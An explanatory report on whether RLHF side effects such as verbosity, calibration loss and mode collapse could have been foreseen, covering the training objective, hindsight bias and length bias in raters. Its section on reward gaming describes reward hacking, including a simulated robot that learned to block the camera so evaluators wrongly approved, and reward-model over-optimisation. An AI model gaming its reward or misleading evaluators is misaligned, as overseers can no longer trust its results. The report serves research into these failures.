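# Were verbosity, calibration loss and mode collapse from preference training predictable?

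## What is preference training, and what are the three side effects?

Preference training means adjusting a language model so that it produces answers people prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well with that network. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These models followed instructions far better than their predecessors, but they also showed three side effects: they wrote at length (verbosity), their confidence became a less reliable guide to whether they were right (calibration loss), and they gave less varied answers when asked the same thing more than once (mode collapse). Some accounts say these effects were discovered after release, while others say anyone could have foreseen them. Deciding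 which is right requires knowing what the training does, how to measure each effect, and when the public got the models.

### Pretraining and honest probabilities

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. This lowers the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

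Log loss encourages calibration because its average is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that in sentences of a certain kind the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that assigns "tea" a probability of q and "coffee" the rest has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. The minimum is exactly at 0.7, the true frequency, so overstating or understating the probability increases the loss. The excess over the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is used for a different purpose below.

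The guarantee concerns only frequencies in text, and text contains many popular errors. A real network also only approaches the minimum. Still, if a question has four lettered options and the next token is the letter of the answer, good next-token probabilities can also be good estimates of how likely each option is to be correct.

This stage produces the base model, which predicts text but is awkward to use as an assistant. In its GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI noted that the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions".

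### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer continues training the model on those demonstrations, often with the same log loss as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage, some from customers and some that the contractors wrote.

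Then come the comparisons. Labelers see two or more answers to one prompt and pick or rank them, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, used this loss for each pair:

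loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is two points ahead, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The labels record which answer was chosen but not why, so the loss falls if the score tracks anything that tends to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones in the data, whether accuracy, tone or length.

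The labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, and the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to such data can only approximate what people think of an answer.

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. No human judges these answers. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using a reward model trained on comparisons of answers to some 33,000 prompts.

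OpenAI reported in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the whole preference training procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Such a result explains why the method spread quickly.

Other laboratories varied the method. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic skipped supervised training on human demonstrations and updated both the reward model and the policy roughly every week with new comparisons. They still trained the reward model on comparisons and used reinforcement learning to train the policy.

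### The objective and its optimum

If the developer simply maximised the reward model's score, the policy could drift anywhere the score happened to be high. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them, π is the policy, and π₀ is the starting model. The KL term is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how much the KL term counts relative to the reward.

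Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In their work, π₀ was the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty does nothing to preserve properties of the base model that fine-tuning had already changed.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out for language models:

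optimal π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The policy that maximizes the objective gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is optimal because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy being trained and this target distribution. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

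To see what β does, suppose two answers are equally likely under the starting model and one scores one point higher than the other.

| β | Probability of the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% |

When β is small, even a small difference in score, whatever its cause, shifts probability strongly toward the higher-scoring answer. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer or answers with the top score. Two answers with exactly the same score keep their original ratio of probabilities at any positive β. β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Comparing the β values of two laboratories therefore requires knowing the spread of their scores.

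The formula describes an ideal end point, and practical training stops short of it. Bai and colleagues found that for much of a training run, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. Korbak and colleagues conceded that their Bayesian account did not yet explain this regularity. Practical training also adds terms that are not in the formula. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement-learning stage because RLHF alone had lowered performance on some academic tests, and they found this more effective than raising β. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which training pushes a model than to how far a given product moved.

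### Measuring the three effects

Each effect is a difference between two models, so the choice of baseline matters. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model combines the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning. Only comparing it with the model at the start of reinforcement learning isolates the effect of training on the reward.

Verbosity here means extra length at equal quality, since a longer answer may cover more of what the user asked. It appears in the policy as a result of length bias, the tendency of raters or a reward model to score an answer higher because it is longer. Researchers can test for length bias by comparing the scores of long and short answers that careful judges consider equally good. They can test for verbosity by comparing the average length of answers before and after training at the same rated quality. Stiennon and colleagues called length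 a confounding factor and re-estimated their models' advantage with length held constant. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described the model as "often excessively verbose" and attributed this partly to trainers who preferred longer answers.

**Calibration.** A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record: of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to an answer, or a percentage that it writes out on request, and the two need not agree. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

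ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) · | share right − average confidence |

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 0.20. If it gives another 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 are right, the gap for that group is zero, and the expected calibration error (ECE) for all 400 is 0.05. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so one has to check each group separately. Calibration also differs from accuracy. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always claims 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers, and a model can get more answers right after training but become less calibrated. OpenAI reported a loss of calibration for GPT-4, whose base model it called "highly calibrated".

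**Mode collapse** is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers or patterns; Korbak and colleagues call it distribution collapse. One measure of diversity is entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the model's answers, where p is the probability of each answer. Entropy is 2 bits when four answers are equally likely, but about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. Longer text has too many possible answers to list, so researchers estimate entropy from the probabilities of sampled answers, or ask the same question many times and measure how similar the answers are in wording or meaning. Repetition within a single answer is a related symptom, but a model can write fluent, varied prose and still produce nearly the same essay every time.

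Sampling settings can make any such comparison unreliable. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at temperature zero it always chooses the most likely one. Stiennon and colleagues ran their final human evaluations at temperature zero because it produced better summaries. At that setting, each model gives essentially one answer per prompt, so the ratings would not reflect a loss of diversity across repeated samples.

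### The release dates

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the paid service that gives developers access to its models. They had been in beta there for more than a year, but that period provided less experience with preference-trained models than its length suggests. Ouyang and colleagues report that the earlier InstructGPT versions from which they took customer prompts had learned from demonstrations alone, with no reward model. OpenAI also said in a footnote that the deployed models used a "slightly different" training method from the one in the paper. Such details also matter for text-davinci-002, a later API model whose training method affects how to interpret the first user reports of mode collapse.

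ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". The date comes from a timeline in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). In that study, OpenAI staff and academic economists counted about 700 million users by July 2025. GPT-4 reached paying ChatGPT subscribers on March 14, 2023, according to the same timeline and OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes.

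November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, is the natural dividing line for the general public. January 2022 is the stricter one, because from then on any developer with API access could notice the side effects in InstructGPT and write about them. A remark from the summer of 2022 came before ChatGPT, but its author may already have used InstructGPT for months.

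## What would count as having predicted a side effect?

Asking people who worked on preference training before 2022 whether anyone foresaw the three side effects would yield weak evidence, even if they answered honestly. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand, and to remember their own forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

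### Hindsight bias

The classic experiments come from *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one outcome as true, with a different outcome for each group, so most of these students read something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes.

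Students who didn't know how the war ended put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, and students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, people who had been told that an outcome happened rated it more likely than people who hadn't. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

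The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. This is a problem for anyone searching old machine-learning papers for warnings, because a passing remark about long outputs looks more important to a reader who already knows that chatbots are verbose.

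In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. Their estimates for the supposed outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, not significantly better than the 10.8 points of students who weren't given this instruction. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome. Those who knew it overshot by 8.7 points. Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how knowing an outcome affects them, though he allowed that some might be aware of the effect but unable to correct for it.

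An earlier study that he describes is closer to the situation of a researcher recalling what they expected in 2021. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They recalled higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed hadn't.

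Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 participants and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated a 1977 study that is closer to this report's subject, on how people judge scientific experiments once they know the results. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a register of replications, gives an effect of 0.40 with 608 participants for that replication.

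*Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight. An exploratory analysis pooling all the comparisons found a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024), but it describes the two null results in almost the same words, so the studies may not be independent.

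There is also some evidence that people can correct for hindsight bias under the right conditions. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave a hindsight estimate and then a foresight estimate for the same event. The average fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, a correction about as large as the usual bias.

It's doubtful how well people can set aside a known outcome when asked. Even if the strongest version of Fischhoff's result is wrong, memory is weak evidence, because nobody can check a recollection without a document. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports that the bias has been found in many experimental and real-world settings and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might work. For preference training, this means going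 back to dated documents and deciding in advance what to accept from them as a prediction.

### Grades of evidence

A document can bear on a side effect in four ways. The examples in this table are invented and use verbosity.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | A dated statement that some failure of a broad kind will occur, without naming the effect | Models will find ways to game a learned score |
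| Derivable consequence | An effect that followed from theory known at the time, whether or not anyone had said so | Published facts about raters, put into the training objective, imply longer answers |
| Specific prediction | A dated statement, made before anyone saw the effect in the relevant systems, that names the effect and its direction | Assistants trained with RLHF will write more than a good answer needs |
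| Prior observation | A dated report of the effect in an earlier or smaller system trained in the same way | A small summariser's summaries grow longer during reinforcement learning at the same rated quality |

These grades aren't ranked from weakest to strongest. A prior observation can be better evidence than a specific prediction, since it rests on data and the prediction may have been a lucky guess.

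A derivable consequence needs the most care because the person deriving it usually does so afterwards, already knowing the result. Requiring a dated source for every premise, including those that now seem too obvious to state, guards against this. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, point to a distinction between inevitability and foreseeability. An effect may have been inevitable given the mathematics of the training objective even though nobody foresaw it, so showing that it was derivable doesn't show that any developer expected it.

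Three rules go with the grades:

1. The statement must be dated before the cut-off. Researchers often revise preprints, so the date that matters is that of the version containing the statement.
2. It must name the effect and its direction. "Preference training will change calibration" doesn't qualify, since calibration could also have improved.
3. Failed predictions from the same source count too. If a paper lists twenty possible failures and three occur, it deserves less credit than a paper that lists four and gets three right.

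The last rule is to record the problems that researchers expected but that never appeared, along with the ones they predicted correctly. Quoting only the correct predictions makes foresight look more common than it was. People who admire a particular forecaster are the most likely to skip this rule.

### The cut-off date

The cut-off could be the release of InstructGPT (January 2022), ChatGPT (November 2022) or GPT-4 (March 2023), and the choice can change a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, October 2022) measures what happens when a policy is optimized too hard against a reward model. It came out nine months too late for the InstructGPT cut-off but about six weeks before ChatGPT. The April 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on Anthropic's assistant also came out between those two releases.

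On the day it released ChatGPT, OpenAI said the model was "often excessively verbose", so the statement can't be a prediction about ChatGPT. It does count as a prior observation if the cut-off is GPT-4's release, three and a half months later. If the cut-off were fourteen months before GPT-4's release, the statement would come too late to count.

January 2022 is the strictest of the three cutoffs and the safest default. However, someone who worked out an effect from theory in the summer of 2022, without ever having used InstructGPT, would get no credit. People easily overestimate foresight, so wrongly denying credit is better than wrongly giving it, as long as one notes every case where a later cutoff would change the verdict.

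### Warnings about gaming the reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces one general warning to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them as a means of control. The better-known later version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, which stands in for what users want. Lambert notes that the score is an imperfect substitute even when it predicts the labelers' preferences well, because labelers in a controlled setting may not want the same things as users.

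In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning and called it reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make more messes to clean up. They also cited real cases, including an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby PC. They suggested that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem" and expected it to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. They also wrote that a learned reward function with many input dimensions may be hackable if it has pathologically high values along even one of them.

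That last remark, made six years early, fits reward models well. But a written answer has many dimensions, including length, tone, formatting and how much it flatters the reader, and the remark applies equally to all of them, so it is only a general warning about the three side effects.

A year later there were observations as well as arguments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained Atari agents and simulated robots using human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. The example people usually cite from this work is in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences*, not in the paper. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that evaluators, who saw a flat image, thought it was grasping the object and approved. The researchers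 fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The paper describes a different failure, in the game Pong. A program that compared clips using the game's true score stood in for the human evaluators. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of its comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

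The two failures had different causes. With the robot, the evaluators were wrong, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would have been wrong too. In Pong, the reward model had captured only part of what the game rewards. Either could happen with a language model, since raters might prefer padded answers, or the reward model might exaggerate a mild preference for them.

The rallies were endless because an agent that neither scores nor concedes has no way to end the point. Nobody had expressed a taste for long rallies, so they aren't an early case of verbosity, though in hindsight they may look like one. Both failures are prior observations of reward gaming in agents that learned from comparisons, but not of verbosity, calibration loss or mode collapse.

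### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues found a way to measure the problem the warning described. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. In the main experiments, they then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy while tracking its gold score.

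They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants that they fitted to the data, the curves were:

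best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole gain is lost when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak.

The researchers also made a prediction that would satisfy any of the rules above. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10). They rightly called this "a true advance prediction", although it predicted only a reward score.

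Some of Gao and colleagues' other results bear on how a developer might have avoided over-optimisation. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while a larger policy didn't over-optimise more. The KL penalty only acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they cautioned that this finding might depend heavily on their settings.

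Later research has supported the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats them as the closest precedent for its own work and notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. It traces the underlying worry back to Norbert Wiener in 1960, decades before language models, so his warning can't have been very specific about them.

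The experiment could also have missed verbosity, because the gold model was itself trained on labelers' choices. If those labelers overrated long answers, the gold model probably did too, and extra padding would have counted as a real improvement.

### Did "the optimiser will exploit the reward" predict verbosity?

People who call verbosity foreseeable often reason roughly as follows. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but the score is an imperfect proxy for quality. The policy will therefore learn features that raise the score without improving the answers, and verbosity is one of them.

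The conclusion that there will be *some* such feature is sound, at least if training goes on long enough. Predicting verbosity also requires the premise that the reward model gives longer answers higher scores at equal quality. The formula for the optimal policy shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose two equally good answers, one long and one short, are equally likely under the starting model, and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1.

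| Reward model's bonus for the long answer | Probability of the long answer after training |
|---|---|
| +0.2 | 88% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 12% |

The training objective is the same in every row. If hurried raters had preferred short answers, the same optimiser would have exploited the same kind of flaw and produced a terse assistant, and people would now say that anyone could have predicted it.

Gao and colleagues discuss a toy model that makes the same point. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the proxy is real and half is noise. The model predicts disappointment, but the noise has no content: nothing in it says whether the wasted half will go into length, flattery or bullet points. (It doesn't even predict that the true score will fall, which is why Gao and colleagues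 concluded that something more than this simple noise was at work.)

Length is one of the easiest things for a language model to vary, so a defender of the argument can reply that it was always the best guess. That was a good reason to plot answer length during training, and a developer who did so would have caught the problem early. But tone and formatting are easy to vary too, and ease of variation doesn't determine whether answers get longer or shorter. Predicting that takes a fact about raters and the reward models fitted to them, which can't be derived by reasoning about optimisers. If someone documented raters' preference for longer answers before January 2022, verbosity could be derived from the argument; otherwise, there was only the general warning.

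### Calibration and diversity under a correct reward

The argument is weaker still for the other two side effects, because both can occur when the reward is correct and the policy isn't exploiting it.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a group. The right answer is "tea" for 70% of them and "coffee" for 30%, and the starting model assigns exactly those probabilities, so it's perfectly calibrated. If training gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, "tea" scores 0.7 on average and "coffee" scores 0.3. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the initial odds of 7 to 3 by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, so the trained model answers "tea" with a probability of 99.2%. That answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's confidence in it is now 29 percentage points too high.

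This isn't reward hacking, because the share of sampled answers that are correct rose from 58% to almost 70%, which is what training rewarded. But the probabilities the model assigns to its answers became less well calibrated. Unlike those probabilities, a percentage that the model writes out on request is visible to raters, who can reward it.

Diversity can disappear in the same way. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four poems, and one really is 0.1 points better than the others. With β at 0.02, the optimal policy writes that poem 98% of the time, so almost every reader gets the same slightly better poem, and the entropy drops from 2 bits to 0.17.

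This happens because a reward model scores one answer at a time. Calibration and diversity are properties of the whole distribution of answers, and only the KL penalty in the objective depends directly on that distribution. A true score can therefore keep rising while calibration and diversity get worse, without the warning of a downturn like the one Gao and colleagues measured. These examples describe the ideal end point, but unlike verbosity, they don't require assuming that raters are flawed.

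The general warning from Goodhart's law can be stretched to cover the loss of calibration and variety, because developers want both and any reward that omits them is an imperfect proxy. Stretched that far, it covers everything developers want but don't reward, so a developer in 2021 who fully accepted it would still not have known to check the model's entropy.

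## Did anyone know that raters reward longer answers?

To predict verbosity before January 2022, someone needed evidence that raters, or the reward models fitted to their ratings, score a longer answer higher than an equally good short one. OpenAI researchers published such evidence in 2020, along with models whose outputs had grown longer as a result. Older work on persuasion and on automatic summaries suggested the same preference, though less directly.

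### Long messages and uninformed readers

People who can't judge an argument on its merits may judge it by its length instead. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler tested this in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985). They had 120 psychology students read an interview in which a graduate student argued against preserving the environment. Every version contained three arguments, each about 160 words in the long versions and 70 to 85 in the short ones, with essentially the same information in both. They also varied the quality of the arguments. The strong ones cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and the weak ones relied on things like the opinion of a friend's father.

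A week or two earlier, the students had listed what they knew about the topic and what they had done about it. Among the 39 with the shortest lists, the long version was clearly more persuasive, moving opinions about 1.5 points closer to the speaker's on a 15-point scale. The quality of the arguments made no significant difference to this group. Length had no detectable effect on the better-informed students. However, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that length sways uninformed readers than that it doesn't sway informed ones.

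Wood and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, in which readers who seemed to rely on simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

A developer who had read this paper in 2021 would have had a reason to suspect length bias, because a labeler comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as the uninformed students. But the developer would not have had proof that people give longer texts better grades. The students also rated how strong, convincing, fair and carefully thought out the message was, which is closer to a labeler's job than changing one's mind about conservation. Length made no significant difference to those ratings, and only made the speaker seem somewhat more expert.

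### Length as a confounder in judging summaries

Researchers who built summarisation systems did ask people to grade texts. According to *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019), they usually compared systems at the same fixed length between 2000 and 2015. When the field moved to neural networks, most researchers dropped this requirement and compared systems that wrote 45 words directly with systems that wrote 85.

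Sun and colleagues showed how much a summary's length affects ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a human-written summary. They tested a system that picked sentences from the article at random. It scored 0.245 when its summaries averaged 43 words and 0.296 when they averaged 85. Length alone caused this difference, which was large enough to change the ranking of published systems.

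They then asked crowd workers to rate six systems' summaries of 60 news articles. The correlation between the average length of a system's summaries and their rated informativeness was 0.96, and they concluded that people generally favour systems that write longer summaries. They said they couldn't tell whether people liked the length itself or the better selection of content that came with it.

A smaller test in the same paper addresses the question more directly. The researchers raised the length limit of a single method, copying the article's opening sentences, from 50 to 110 words. Average informativeness rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The rating for how efficiently the summary conveyed the main point fell only from 4.58 to 4.32, so raters rewarded the extra content much more than they penalised the extra length.

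This paper came out in June 2019, two and a half years before the InstructGPT release. It covers only raters, because nobody trained a model on the ratings.

### OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study

Stiennon and colleagues did train models on ratings, and they expected a summary's length to affect how good it seemed. Partly to reduce this effect, they limited their supervised training data to Reddit posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. Their instructions to labelers listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, with "short and to-the-point" fifth, after essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose.

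The models' summaries still grew longer, within the limit. In its blog post on the study, OpenAI explained that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models "converged to the longest allowable length". OpenAI published this explanation more than a year before it made InstructGPT the default on its API.

The researchers then estimated how much of their models' success was due to length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labelers' choices from which policy had written each summary and the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of equal length. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after this correction. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and a model of the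 same size with supervised training only.

Raters' underlying preference for longer summaries was mild. Stiennon and colleagues report how often raters chose the longer of two summaries from the same model, in a table that also shows how often their larger reward model scored the longer one higher.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Labelers chose the longer | Reward model chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
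| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised only | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised only | 56.9% | 60.3% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 59.8% |

The researchers compared some of the first row's summaries themselves and chose the longer one 55.5% of the time, with a standard error of about four points. That is close to the labelers' rate, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the labelers' preference for longer summaries. In the other two rows, the reward model's judgments were somewhat more closely tied to length than the labelers' were.

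These percentages can't show whether the longer summary was better. The best evidence on that comes from a test in which people edited summaries to improve them, and then other people and the reward model each compared the edited version with the original. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, and the human judges preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the human judges still preferred it 76.2% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time. (Those figures are from the appendix. The main text gives 76.4% and 62.6% for shorter edits.) Because the edits were meant as improvements, the researchers had independent reason to think the shorter version was better, and the reward model got this wrong more often than people did. They stated that their reward models were biased towards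 longer summaries.

The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, also tended to reward one kind of padding. The researchers took summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller model scored the padded version higher about two times out of three. The larger one did better, scoring the original higher about three times out of four.

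The growth in length also carried over to summarising news articles, which the models hadn't trained on, though nobody had asked for longer summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model averaged 127 characters after supervised training and 175 after reinforcement learning, a 38% increase.

So the researchers had already observed that outputs grew longer under RLHF, and had identified the cause. But they discussed length mainly as a confounder that made it harder to tell how good their models were. They thought the right balance between brevity and coverage was partly arbitrary, and with a limit of 48 tokens, no summary could become long enough to annoy readers.

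### From summaries to ChatGPT

A year later, researchers at OpenAI tried to prevent this bias in labelers' judgments. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) cites the 2020 result and warns that comparing summaries of different lengths can produce "systematic preferences for longer summaries" if labelers value information more than concision. Labelers therefore had to choose the summary that made better use of its length, judging, for example, whether a 100-token summary used its 100 tokens better than a 200-token summary used its 200. The researchers found that length then had no significant effect on judged quality. They also cut summaries off at between 128 and 384 tokens, depending on how much of the book each one covered.

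So by September 2021, OpenAI had a written warning about the effect and a countermeasure that seemed to work. The countermeasure suits summaries better than conversation, because a summary has a natural target length, while someone who asks a chatbot why the sky is blue might want one sentence or five paragraphs. Judging each answer against its own length budget would make a padded answer lose to a compact one of the same length, but it wouldn't teach the model which budget to choose.

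The next system was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a web browser. Singhal and colleagues (2023) list the December 2021 WebGPT paper among the works that noted longer outputs after RLHF, and say that researchers had largely dismissed the increase as an artefact of the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers that a helpful answer shouldn't be overly long or rambling. The instruction shows awareness of the problem but isn't a forecast, and labelers in the 2020 study had also been told to value concision. Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano co-wrote both papers, so at least some of the people who built InstructGPT had seen a model produce longer outputs because labelers preferred them.

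In the ChatGPT launch post of November 2022, OpenAI attributed the model's verbosity to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues". These are the two premises of the argument that verbosity was predictable, one about raters and one about optimisers. OpenAI published this explanation on the day of release, before most users had tried the product.

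In 2020, raters' preference for longer answers was described as a confounder in an experiment. By 2022, the same preference was described as causing a fault in a product, because ChatGPT's task did not limit answers to 48 tokens.

### How a mild preference produces long answers

Even a preference this weak could visibly change how a model writes. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(reward/β), so a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

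Suppose raters compare two equally good answers, one 100 tokens longer than the other, and choose the longer one 62% of the time. A reward model that fits this preference scores the longer answer 0.5 higher, because 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) is 0.62. If the score rises steadily with length, each extra token adds 0.005. If β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, each extra token multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(0.005/0.05), or about 1.105.

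Ten extra tokens multiply the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by 2.7, and a hundred multiply them by about 22,000. Raters comparing two answers a hundred tokens apart would choose the longer one only 62% of the time, but an optimal policy would produce it almost always if the two had started out equally likely.

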